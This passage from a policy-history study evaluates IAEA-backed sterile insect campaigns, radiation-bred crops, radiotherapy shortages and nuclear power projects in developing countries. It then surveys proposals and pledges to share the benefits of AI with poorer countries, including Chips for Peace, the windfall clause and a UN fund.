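| 5 | 0 | 31,250 |

Insecticide and sterile insects are equally effective at first, but sterile insects become more effective as the pest becomes rarer, because they increasingly outnumber the survivors. It therefore makes sense to reduce the population with insecticide first, then release sterile males to eliminate the rest. The calculation ignores flies arriving from outside, and factory-reared males usually compete less well than wild ones, so real campaigns need a higher ratio of sterile to wild males.

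The US Department of Agriculture cleared screwworm from the island of Curaçao in 1954 and later from the United States. In 1988 the fly turned up in Libya, probably with imported livestock. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), with help from the IAEA, led a campaign that cost about $75 million and released about 1.3 billion sterile flies from a Mexican factory. Confirmed cases fell from more than 12,000 in 1990 to six in 1991. Inspectors also treated wounds and controlled animal movements, but these measures had not eliminated the fly on their own.

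Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, had tsetse flies, which carry a disease that weakens and kills cattle. From 1988 farmers and officials treated cattle with insecticide and hung insecticide-soaked screens in parts of the forest, which reduced the number of flies but did not eliminate them. Between August 1994 and December 1997, light aircraft released more than 8.5 million sterile males over the island, which covers about 1,650 square kilometres. Sterile males outnumbered wild ones by more than 50 to 1 in mid-1995 and 100 to 1 by the end of the year. Traps caught the last wild fly in September 1996.

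Unguja is an island, so flies could not easily return. Tsetse flies infest about 10 million square kilometres of mainland Africa, and Unguja's area is about 0.02 per cent of that. On a continent, releases of sterile flies may have to continue indefinitely. The United States and Panama kept screwworm out of Central America for years with a permanent barrier of sterile flies, but the pest broke through in 2023 and had reached northern Mexico by September 2025.

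The IAEA deserves credit for adapting an American technique, controlling pests by releasing sterile insects, for use in poorer countries. An anniversary article in Nuclear Engineering International is too generous in listing the eradication of insects such as the tsetse fly among the achievements that followed from Atoms for Peace. Tsetse flies are still widespread, and Knipling had the idea of releasing sterile insects in the 1930s, before Atoms for Peace began.

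### Crops from irradiated seed

Plant breeders look for useful differences between plants, and radiation gives them more to choose from. A breeder exposes several thousand seeds to a dose of gamma rays low enough for many to survive. The rays alter the seeds' DNA at random. Most new traits stay hidden in the first generation, so the breeder lets the plants fertilise themselves and searches thousands of their offspring for traits such as shorter stems or earlier ripening. Nearly all the offspring are useless, and the few promising ones go through years of further selection and field trials. The gamma rays do not make the seed or the crop radioactive.

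One of the most successful results was NIAB-78, a cotton variety from a nuclear research institute in Faisalabad, Pakistan. Farmers began planting it in 1983, and it became one of the country's main varieties. Pakistan's average yield roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the 1991–92 season, to about 770 kilograms of lint per hectare. But farmers were also using more insecticide and fertiliser, so the national figures can't show how much of the increase came from the new variety. Leaf curl virus, to which NIAB-78 was susceptible, then spread through the crop, and production fell by more than a third in two seasons.

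Bangladesh allows a rare comparison between radiation and conventional breeding. In the north, poor families used to run short of food and work in the weeks before the main rice harvest. Binadhan-7, a rice bred from irradiated seed, ripens in about 115 days, roughly a month sooner than the older variety BR11, so farmers can harvest before the worst of the shortage and plant another crop. However, Bangladesh's rice institute had released BRRI dhan33, a conventionally bred variety that ripened almost as quickly, ten years before Binadhan-7. Binadhan-7 was a useful addition with a somewhat higher yield, but farmers would have had an early rice without it.

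The FAO and IAEA keep a database of more than 3,400 mutant varieties that breeders have registered, from over 200 plant species. The total does not measure how widely these varieties were grown, since one that nobody planted counts as much as a widely planted one such as NIAB-78. It also includes hundreds of ornamental flowers, as well as plants bred with chemicals instead of radiation. About half the entries come from China, Japan and India, which had strong breeding institutes of their own and would have produced many new varieties anyway.

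In 2023 the two organisations started Atoms4Food, which combines crop breeding, pest control, soil and water studies, food safety and nutrition in packages for individual countries. Nearly three years later the G-77 and China welcomed the initiative but were still looking forward to "its effective implementation". It is too early to judge the initiative by its effect on harvests.

### Radiotherapy

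Radiation damages the DNA of tumour cells so that they stop dividing. Staff scan the patient, then a medical physicist plans beams from several directions that overlap at the tumour, so the surrounding tissue gets a lower dose. The patient usually comes back every weekday for several weeks, because healthy cells recover between sessions better than most tumour cells do.

A hospital can produce a radiotherapy beam in two ways. A cobalt-60 unit contains a radioactive source made in a reactor, usually abroad. It is fairly simple to run, but the source loses half its strength every 5.3 years. A linear accelerator fires electrons at a metal target to make X-rays. It can treat patients more precisely and contains no radioactive source, but it needs steady electricity, cooling and engineers who can repair it.

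Tabatabaei, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Assessment of Megavoltage External Beam Radiation Therapy Facilities*, estimated how many machines each country needs. They multiplied the number of cases of each cancer by the share of patients who should receive radiotherapy, added an allowance for repeat treatments, and assumed that one machine can treat 450 patients a year. By this measure, the world was 7,944 machines short in 2022.

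| Country income group | Share of need that existing machines could meet | Shortage of machines |
|---|---|---|
| High | 103% | none (surplus of 319) |
| Upper middle | 50% | 5,194 |
| Lower middle | 34% | 2,946 |
| Low | 7.9% | 541 |

They also found 35 countries and territories, 20 of them in Africa, for which the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres lists no machine or has no data. Together these have about 123,000 new cancer patients a year. The number without radiotherapy is probably a little lower, since some of those with no data may have a machine. *Implementing Remote Radiotherapy Planning to Increase Patient Flow*, a plan for a study at a Johannesburg hospital, gives a higher figure of 55 countries.

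Progress is hard to measure with such data. The IAEA (2016) reported that at least 36 nations had no radiotherapy equipment, almost the same number as in the latest study. Access in Africa seems to have improved somewhat. In March 2020, the IAEA found 26 of the continent's 54 countries without radiotherapy, compared with at most 20 now. Sierra Leone plans its first radiotherapy centre at Kerry Town, near Freetown, but was still discussing how to pay for it in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *En Sierra Leone, un premier centre de radiothérapie en projet* (2026).

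The IAEA's main response is Rays of Hope, a programme it launched in 2022 to help poorer countries set up or expand radiotherapy and medical imaging. More than 100 countries have joined, and donors have offered over €100 million, according to the IAEA's *Partner With Us*. Established hospitals that the agency calls Anchor Centres train staff from neighbouring countries. By February 2026 the programme had delivered ten linear accelerators, Devdiscourse's *World Cancer Day* (2026) reports. Some went to richer countries, such as Kenya and Paraguay, but even all ten would have covered less than 2 per cent of the shortage in low-income countries.

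Malawi opened its first public radiotherapy centre under the programme in July 2025, with two accelerators and a cobalt unit. The centre treated just over 100 patients in its first six months. At 450 patients per machine per year, its three machines could have treated about 675 in that time. A low total does not mean the centre has failed, since it needs time to train staff and build up referrals, and its patients received treatment that the public health system could not previously provide in Malawi. But the number of machines delivered is a poor guide to the number of people treated. In El Salvador, one of the first hospitals to receive a mammography unit screened 137 women in about seven months, fewer than one per working day.

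Shortages of staff and money can leave equipment idle. In UICC's *Radiotherapy in cancer care* (2026), the oncologist Surbhi Grover argues that governments often treat radiotherapy as a separate purchase, although patients also need surgery, drugs and early diagnosis. The same article describes professionals who train abroad and come home before there is a machine to use. In South Africa, which has long had radiotherapy, some patients wait months or years.

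### Would simpler methods have worked?

Hamblin, the historian who reads Atoms for Peace as propaganda, also argues in *The Wretched Atom* that governments and the IAEA often promoted radiation for problems that poor countries could have solved by simpler means. The IAEA was created to promote atomic energy, so it had little reason to recommend better fly traps to a farm ministry, even if they were the cheapest way to control a pest.

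Hamblin's argument is strongest for crops. The short-stemmed wheat and rice that greatly increased Asian harvests from the 1960s came from ordinary cross-breeding, and irradiated seed has produced nothing on that scale. Radiation can be useful when existing plants lack the trait a breeder wants. But breeders cannot aim it at a particular gene, and they still have to do most of the selection and testing that cross-breeding requires.

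The evidence on insects is more mixed. In 2001 and 2002 Botswana sprayed insecticide from aircraft over about 16,000 square kilometres of the Okavango Delta, an area about ten times the size of Unguja, and eliminated the tsetse flies there. It had planned to release sterile males after the spraying but did not need them. The IAEA replies that insecticide sometimes falls short. Unguja supports this, since six years of using insecticide-treated cattle and screens had not cleared the island of flies. A heavier insecticide campaign might have worked, but nobody tried one. Libya is a better case for sterile insects because screwworm campaigns had no other method that could eradicate the fly across a large area.

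Hamblin's criticism is weakest when applied to radiotherapy. Surgeons cannot remove many advanced cervical cancers, for example, and drugs alone rarely cure them. Radiotherapy accounts for only about 5 per cent of the cost of cancer care, according to UICC. A health ministry might reasonably fund vaccination or screening first, but these do not help a patient who already has an advanced tumour.

Few independent evaluations exist that could settle some of these arguments. The IAEA described its 1984 review as "an evaluation in a limited sense only", because its purpose was to find better ways to help developing countries. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the impact of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme on development was unclear and that the IAEA lacked adequate measures of it. A useful evaluation would compare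 farms or patients that received help with similar ones that did not, and include the cost of the best non-nuclear alternative. In June 2026 the EU noted that the IAEA was working on verifiable indicators of results.

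## Nuclear power in developing countries, 2005–2026

Orders for nuclear plants from developing countries fell to almost none in the 1980s and 1990s and rose again after about 2005. Oil and gas had become expensive, China was starting to build dozens of reactors, and Russia was offering to lend buyers most of the price of a plant.

### The count in November 2026

Nine developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America now have a power reactor connected to the grid. The table starts from a January 2026 list in the IAEA's reactor database, *In Operation & Suspended Operation*, and adds the six reactors that China and Bangladesh have connected since. The shares of electricity are for 2025 and come from *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

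| Country | Reactors | Capacity (MW) | Share of electricity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 63 | 62,100 | 5.0% |
| India | 21 | 7,550 | 3.2% |
| Pakistan | 6 | 3,260 | 16.5% |
| Brazil | 2 | 1,880 | 2.2% |
| South Africa | 2 | 1,850 | 5.5% |
| Argentina | 3 | 1,640 | 7.3% |
| Mexico | 2 | 1,550 | 3.9% |
| Bangladesh | 1 | 1,080 | none yet |
| Iran | 1 | 920 | 1.3% |
| Total | 101 | about 81,800 | |

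The table leaves out South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which are now rich, and Armenia, Belarus and Ukraine, whose reactors are Soviet or Russian. It also leaves out four Indian reactors that the IAEA lists as suspended. Counts differ slightly between sources, partly because governments report their own data to the IAEA, sometimes late, as the German safety organisation GRS points out. For example, the World Nuclear Association already counts 65 reactors in China.

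China has about three quarters of the capacity and India 9 per cent. The other seven countries have 17 reactors and 12,200 MW between them, slightly less capacity than Canada. None of the nine is a low-income country. South Africa, the only African country among them, has a single French-built plant near Cape Town that dates from the 1980s.

In 1974 the IAEA forecast that developing countries would have 167,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 1990. In 2026 they have about 113,000 MW, even counting South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

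### How much credit belongs to Atoms for Peace?

China benefited very little directly from the American programme. It got its first research reactor from the Soviet Union, joined the IAEA only in 1984, and could not buy American reactors until an agreement took effect in 1998. Chinese engineers designed its first power reactor, a 300 MW unit at Qinshan that joined the grid in 1991. China then bought plants from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, and its factories made more of the parts each time. Much of the fleet is based on a French design that Chinese companies enlarged and built in series. The French had developed their reactors under licence from Westinghouse, so American technology also reached China through France, as a commercial product.

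India benefited more from foreign help. Over a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974, and an American company built Tarapur. But most of the reactors India runs today are its own versions of the Canadian design at Rajasthan, which Indian companies learned to build after Canada withdrew. Two Russian reactors at Kudankulam provide about a quarter of the operating capacity. India began work on two more of its own reactors, at Kaiga, in March 2026.

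Among the other seven countries, Pakistan gets by far the largest share of its electricity from reactors. China supplied all six of Pakistan's reactors and lent much of the money for them. American companies supplied only three of the seven countries' 17 reactors, two in Mexico and one in Brazil.

The programme can reasonably be credited with helping to train the people who started several of these industries. It deserves much less credit for the electricity, since 85 per cent of the capacity is in two countries that could build their own reactors. Growth still follows that pattern, and IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* describes it as increasingly concentrated in countries with established nuclear supply chains.

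### Four newcomers

Since 2012, four countries in Asia and Africa that had no nuclear power have begun building large plants. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, supplies the plants in three of them.

| Plant | Supplier | Reactors | Price | Main source of money | Earlier target for first power | Actual or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah, Emirates | KEPCO, South Korea | 4 × 1,400 MW | $24–32 billion | Abu Dhabi government | 2017 | 2020 |
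| Rooppur, Bangladesh | Rosatom | 2 × 1,200 MW | $12.65 billion | Russian state loan | 2023 | November 2026 |
| Akkuyu, Turkey | Rosatom | 4 × 1,200 MW | about $20 billion | Rosatom, as owner | 2023 | early 2027 |
| El Dabaa, Egypt | Rosatom | 4 × 1,200 MW | $25–30 billion | Russian state loan | 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

Governments chose the sites for three of these plants decades ago. Pakistan chose Rooppur in 1963, when Bangladesh was its eastern province. Turkey licensed the Akkuyu site in 1976, and Egypt chose El Dabaa in the early 1980s.

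**Barakah**, in the United Arab Emirates, is the most successful project. KEPCO, the South Korean utility, won the contract in 2009 at a price of about $20 billion. In 2016 the owners put the full cost at $24.4 billion, and later estimates reach $32 billion. Abu Dhabi's government lent $16.2 billion and South Korea's export bank $2.5 billion, at interest rates they did not announce. An Emirati state company owns 82 per cent of the venture and KEPCO owns the other 18. The Emirates buy uranium and enrichment from several countries, and a Korean company makes the fuel assemblies. In an agreement with the United States, the Emirates gave up any right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

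All four of the Emirates' reactors were on the grid by 2024. In 2025 they produced 22 per cent of the country's electricity, with a load factor of about 85 per cent. The builders had finished the first reactor in 2018, but it was not fuelled until 2020, partly because its operators were not ready. Eisenhower had assured his advisers in 1955 that a country could train operators in the time it took to build a reactor. The Emirates needed longer, even though they hired experienced foreigners and sent students to South Korea. Few poor countries could afford to leave such an expensive plant idle for two years.

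### Borrowing from Moscow

Bangladesh and Egypt are buying their nuclear plants with Russian government loans. The loans mostly pay Rosatom and its subcontractors, so much of the money stays in Russia. Rosatom trains the staff and supplies the fuel, while each country owns its finished plant and must repay its loan.

Russia lent Bangladesh $11.38 billion for the Rooppur plant, or 90 per cent of the price. The interest rate floats but cannot exceed 4 per cent, and Bangladesh has 28 years to repay, including ten years of grace. If Bangladesh repaid the full price over 30 years at 4 per cent interest, the capital cost would be about 4.8 cents per kWh at a load factor of 80 per cent, compared with 8.9 cents at 10 per cent interest. These figures exclude interest during construction.

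But the debt is in dollars, and Bangladeshis pay for electricity in taka. A dollar cost about 78 taka when the two sides signed the main contract in December 2015 and about 122 in 2025, so each instalment costs over 50% more in taka. Nuclear Engineering International lists the devaluation, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as reasons to consider nine years a reasonable time to build the plant. American sanctions on Russian banks also prevented Bangladesh from sending some of its payments, so it had to set the money aside at home.

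Rooppur's first reactor supplied electricity on 17 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). The first connection was a test at 350 MW, planned to last eight to ten hours. Regular supply at full power will follow a ten-month trial, so it is unlikely before late 2027. The World Nuclear Association expects the second reactor to start up in 2027.

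Sources disagree about the price of El Dabaa. In 2016 Egypt's official gazette published the terms of a $25 billion Russian loan at 3 per cent interest, meant to cover 85 per cent of the cost, which implies a total of nearly $30 billion. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in October that President Vladimir Putin had put the whole plant at $25 billion and the loans at $23.5 billion. Even on the lower loan figure, interest at 3 per cent would be about $700 million a year before Egypt repaid any of the loan. The Egyptian pound has also fallen from about 9 to the dollar in early 2016 to around 50 in 2025.

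The contracts for Egypt's El Dabaa plant took effect in December 2017, but work on the first reactor began only in July 2022. Rosatom's director, Alexei Likhachev, expects it to supply electricity in 2028 and the other three reactors to follow by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Egypt says 1st nuclear power plant on track for 2028 grid connection* (2026). A month earlier, Egypt's electricity minister had told Russian reporters that the first unit would be finished in 2029 (Prime, 2026). World Nuclear News' *Reactor components completed for El Dabaa 1* (2026) reports that Rosatom has made all the main parts of that reactor, and the two governments are discussing more reactors.

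### Build, own, operate

Under a 2010 agreement, Rosatom pays for Turkey's Akkuyu plant, owns it, runs it and sells the electricity, so Turkey is not borrowing to build it. Turkey has committed to buy 70 per cent of the output of the first two reactors and 30 per cent of that of the other two, for 15 years, at an average of 12.35 US cents per kWh. Rosatom can sell the rest on the open market.

This model, called build-own-operate, moves the main construction risks from the customer to the supplier. Rosatom covers any cost overruns. If the plant opens late, Turkey has to find other electricity in the meantime, but unlike the Philippines with Bataan, it makes no payments on an idle reactor.

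In return, Turkey agreed to a high price. At a load factor of 85 per cent, the guaranteed purchases would be about 16.6 billion kWh a year and cost some $2 billion. Over 15 years, Turkey would pay about $30 billion for half the output of a plant it does not own, although that sum also covers fuel, staff and repairs. The contract fixes the price in dollars, so Turkey also bears the exchange-rate risk.

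Loss of control may be the larger drawback. Rosatom, a Russian state company, will produce about a tenth of Turkey's electricity from a plant on the Turkish coast. The agreement lets other investors buy a stake of up to 49 per cent, but Rosatom keeps the majority. Rosatom's head, Likhachev, has said that some Turkish entities are interested in investing and would strengthen the project's finances, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026).

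The model also exposes the customer to the supplier's troubles with third countries. The German company Siemens held back electrical equipment that Akkuyu needed to connect to the grid, and Rosatom had to order replacements from China. In June 2026 Likhachev planned to load fuel in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP's Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). By November he hoped for fuel in December and electricity in January or February. Engineers were then still testing the reactor with dummy fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026).

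Russia is now willing to lend a poor country nearly the whole price of a reactor at a low rate, which solves a problem that Atoms for Peace never did. This lending has also made Russia and China dominant. The International Energy Agency calculates in its *Global Energy Review 2026* that 94 per cent of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Buyers can also choose Western designs, but few Western governments will match Russia's credit.

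### Small reactors again

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are the latest proposed solution to the problem of small grids. The IAEA uses the term for reactors of up to 300 MW. Companies are developing more than 100 designs. Promoters accept that small reactors lose economies of scale, but they expect to make up for this by building identical units in factories, so that each costs less than the one before.

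Hunt (2026) describes the agency's latest forecasts in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. In the high case, the world would have 284,000 MW of SMRs by 2060, or roughly 950 units of 300 MW, and in the low case about 400 units. SMRs would provide 40 per cent of new nuclear capacity in Latin America and in South-East Asia. In the low case, they would provide 23 per cent of the world's new capacity by 2060, whereas the previous year's low case gave them 5 per cent by 2050. The extra decade accounts for some of the increase, but two IAEA economists had good reason to warn in the 1970s that such forecasts depended on the forecaster's optimism.

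Evidence from actual projects is less encouraging. Argentina began building CAREM, a reactor of about 30 MW, in 2014. The World Nuclear Association lists its construction as suspended, while *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, published by WNISR, an independent group often critical of the industry, calls it abandoned. In the United States, a group of small utilities planned a 462 MW plant with six NuScale reactors. The plant's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the expected price of its electricity rose from 5.8 to 8.9 cents per kWh, even after a federal subsidy of about 3 cents. Too few utilities signed up, and the group cancelled the plant in November 2023.

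| Project | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale plant, United States (cancelled) | 462 MW | $9.3 billion | $20,100 |
| Darlington SMRs, Canada (2025 estimate) | 4 × 300 MW | about $15 billion | $12,500 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States (large) | 2 × 1,117 MW | about $35 billion | $15,700 |
| Rooppur, Bangladesh (large) | 2 × 1,080 MW | $12.65 billion | $5,900 |

The capacities exclude the power each plant uses itself, and the accounting differs between projects. Much of the cost gap between Rooppur and the North American plants comes from wages, regulation and the builder's recent experience, so the fairest comparison is between plants in the same country. The cancelled small plant would have cost more per kilowatt than Vogtle, which is notorious for its overruns.

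Darlington will be the better test because its owner, Ontario Power Generation, plans to build four identical units. Construction of the first started in June 2026. By November the company was preparing to revise the cost and timetable.

Buyers seem to have noticed the economies of scale. In 2024 Uzbekistan agreed to buy six 55 MW Russian reactors, but it now plans two of that size and two of about 1,000 MW. SMRs vary widely in size, and a 300 MW unit would still be too large for Jamaica under the one-tenth rule. A cheap 50 MW reactor would be a breakthrough for countries like Jamaica, but nobody has built one yet.

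### Tripling nuclear power

At the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, France led a group of about 20 countries that pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050, as Power Technology reported. More have joined since. Ghana and Jamaica signed, though neither has a power reactor. The pledge is a shared global goal and, like Eisenhower's offer, does not set aside any reactors or money for poor countries.

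Tripling capacity would mean reaching 1,177,000 MW, according to the IAEA. In September 2026 the agency raised its high case for 2050 to 1,045,000 MW; its low case is 641,000 MW. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives 1,457,000 MW, but that assumes every government meets its targets.

To triple nuclear capacity on time, the world would have to add about 32,000 MW a year, net of closures. In 2025 it opened 3,000 MW and closed 3,000 MW, according to the IEA. Construction began on ten reactors that year, nine in China and one in Russia. The number of countries building reactors fell from 16 to 11 in two years, according to RenewEconomy's report on the 2026 edition of the WNISR.

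The World Bank's change of policy could matter more to developing countries than the pledge. In June 2025 its board agreed to consider nuclear projects again, 66 years after its only nuclear loan. The Bank said it would start by helping countries extend the lives of existing reactors and improve their grids, and would also work to speed up the development of SMRs. Starting with existing reactors is sensible because extending a reactor's life is much cheaper than building a new one, but it helps countries that already have reactors, such as Pakistan and South Africa, before those that have none, such as Ghana.

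Fifteen months later, the IAEA cited "renewed engagement" by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank as one reason for its higher forecasts. The passage Hunt quotes mentions no specific loan. The World Bank would also struggle to pay for large plants on its own. Its main lending arm commits around $40 billion a year across all countries and purposes, and Russia's loans for El Dabaa alone exceed half that amount.

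### Solar power and batteries in the Emirates

A country deciding on its first reactor can now consider solar power with battery storage, an option that hardly existed when the Emirates ordered the Barakah nuclear plant. In January 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, announced a solar plant designed to deliver a constant 1,000 MW. It will have 5,200 MW of solar panels, and its batteries will store 19 million kWh, enough to supply 1,000 MW for 19 hours. The plant will cost about $6 billion and is due to start in 2027.

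The capital cost of the two plants can be compared using the same formula, at 5 per cent interest:

| Plant | Cost | Yearly output | Repayment period | Capital cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah, low estimate | $24.4 billion | 39.8 billion kWh | 30 years | 4.0 cents |
| Barakah, high estimate | $32 billion | 39.8 billion kWh | 30 years | 5.2 cents |
| Solar with batteries | $6 billion | 8.8 billion kWh | 30 years | 4.5 cents |
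| Solar with batteries | $6 billion | 8.8 billion kWh | 20 years | 5.5 cents |

The shorter period allows for batteries wearing out before the panels do. On these figures, the capital costs are about equal. Barakah also needs fuel and a large staff, and its price is in 2010s dollars and would be higher after inflation, so a new reactor would probably cost more than the solar plant today. However, the solar plant's output is still a design figure, whereas Barakah's has been measured. A dusty or overcast week could leave the batteries without enough charge, and the reactors may run for 60 years or more.

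The Emirates also have empty desert and very little cloud. Bangladesh has a long monsoon and hardly any spare land, and a solar plant supplying power day and night would need many more panels and batteries there than in the Emirates for the same output. The case for nuclear power is stronger in Bangladesh than in Abu Dhabi, provided the loan stays cheap.

China builds reactors more cheaply than almost any other country, but it is adding solar power much faster than nuclear power. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report (WNISR) estimates that the solar plants China added in 2025 can generate about 15 times as much electricity as its new nuclear capacity.

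Solar power also avoids the problem of unit size, because customers can buy as little as one panel. Pakistan imported about 17,000 MW of panels in 2024, mostly for homes, farms and factories whose owners were tired of expensive and unreliable grid power. At a load factor of 16 per cent, those panels would produce about 24 billion kWh a year, as much as the country's six reactors did in 2025. The panels produce nothing after dark, so their owners still need the grid or a battery. But they buy less grid power during the day, which leaves other customers to cover more of the fixed cost of Pakistan's power stations, including the reactors.

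## What developing countries have been promised from AI, 2023–2026

While Russia and China were lending money for reactors, governments, companies and the UN began offering developing countries a share in artificial intelligence. The most ambitious AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, promised "broadly distributed benefits" in its 2018 charter, a phrase that, like Eisenhower's offer of electricity, leaves unclear who will get what.

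### What countries could share, and why they would

Benefit-sharing means that countries with no leading AI developers get access to AI, the means of building it, or income from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options by stage of production. A country can receive the inputs, which are skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). It can receive access to finished models through an app, a paid connection to the developer's servers or a free download. Or it can receive money from company profits or taxes.

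Money is the most flexible form of help because a government can spend it on clinics if those are needed more than AI. Cheap access to finished models helps people soonest but leaves them dependent on a foreign company. Compute and training might let a country build its own systems, but each input is of little use without the others. A donated data centre, for example, needs engineers, data and steady electricity.

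Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the interests of the states that lead in AI. These can conflict. Cloud computing, in which the user rents distant machines, appeals to donors partly because they can reduce or withdraw it at any time, but a recipient that wants independence would see this as a danger. A country that has planned around a supplier's promise may be worse off when the promise is broken than if nobody had promised anything. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences where the benefits go.

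There are also good arguments against sharing AI. Markets may spread it without any help. Donors may not pay. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Wider access to powerful models also makes them easier to misuse, for example to design a biological weapon.

The effect of sharing on competition depends on what is shared. A country that expects part of the winner's profits has less reason to take risks in a race to build advanced AI. But a country that receives the technology may get close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

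In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that sharing the benefits of advanced technology is a matter of justice. They claim that everyone is entitled to material benefits, not just an opportunity to benefit. One of their arguments is that inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up. They accept that their human rights argument is weaker for AI at present, because people can still meet most basic needs without it. They also leave open how to deliver the benefits, which is the subject of most of the practical disagreement.

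### Proposals modelled on nuclear institutions

Several researchers have proposed combining benefits with safety rules, as the IAEA and the NPT do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would promote research, access and benefit-sharing while also setting safeguards for the most powerful models and checking that countries follow them.

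Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that follow the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Very few companies can make these chips, so suppliers could enforce the rule. The plan assumes that the best AI will continue to need huge numbers of these chips. It offers most to countries that can afford large data centres, since permission to import chips is little use to a government that can't afford them.

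"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, takes its name from Atoms for Peace. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other members, and keep high-risk models from non-members. Dennis and colleagues explain that the benefits would give countries a reason to join and accept the rules. But a country that joined mainly because it feared losing access to AI might comply without thinking the arrangement was fair.

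*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes separate bodies for spreading AI's benefits and for inspection. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or develop AI systems for people whom companies serve badly, working with local businesses and governments. Member states and development programmes would pay for it. No government has set up any of these bodies.

### The windfall clause

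In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The threshold would be a share of world economic output, so an ordinary successful company would pay nothing.

Suppose a company gave away 1 per cent of the part of its annual profit that fell between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profit above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the lower rate would start at a profit of $120 billion and the higher rate at $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give $0.8 billion, and one with a profit of $2 trillion would give about $171 billion.

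The promise costs little to make early, when profits on that scale are unlikely, and it would pay out most if a few companies captured much of the world's income, the outcome that worries people most. But it would be hard to enforce. A company that owed $171 billion would have a strong incentive to avoid paying, and its shareholders might sue if it paid voluntarily. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest making the commitment legally binding from the start. Someone would also have to decide who received the money.

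OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to the non-profit that controls it. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26 per cent in the company. The stake could still make the foundation extremely rich, but the arrangement reserves no money for developing countries.

### Public money

Governments and international organisations have announced several funds:

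| Pledge | Date | Amount | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others | November 2023 | £80 million | Funding projects by July 2025 |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | September 2024 | $100 million | Spending unclear |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Proposed September 2024 | $1–3 billion | Not set up by July 2026 |
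| Africa AI Fund | April 2025 | $60 billion | Preliminary in July 2025 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, from the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme | February 2026 | $10 billion | Preparing to start in October 2026 |

The larger pledges are the least advanced. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, mentions the $60 billion African fund and warns that several such announcements did not identify a clear source of money. Eight months after the AI 10 Billion Initiative launched, officials met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). It will begin in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026).

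The history of the UN's own fund goes back further, to September 2024, when member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The compact asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI skills and equipment, but it did not create a fund. The UN's tracking page for this request, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone as completed, but that milestone only required him to deliver a report with his suggestions.

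The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A tier 0 country typically has weak internet connections, little compute, few specialists and no AI strategy. The fund would spend two to four years moving a group of these countries to tier 1, where universities or ministries have basic computers, and hospitals, schools or farms are testing a few uses of AI. If $1 billion to $3 billion were divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get $11 million to $33 million. The compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million. The fund could therefore help a country adapt existing models, but not build a leading one.

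Guterres asked for the money at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is $3 billion", he said, which he described as less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true only of the very largest companies. The summit was part of a series that began in Britain in 2023, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The New Delhi summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely, which does not commit any country to pay.

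Five months later, Guterres was still saying that recommendations for the fund would come soon, according to the Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Nearly two years after the compact, the fund still did not exist.

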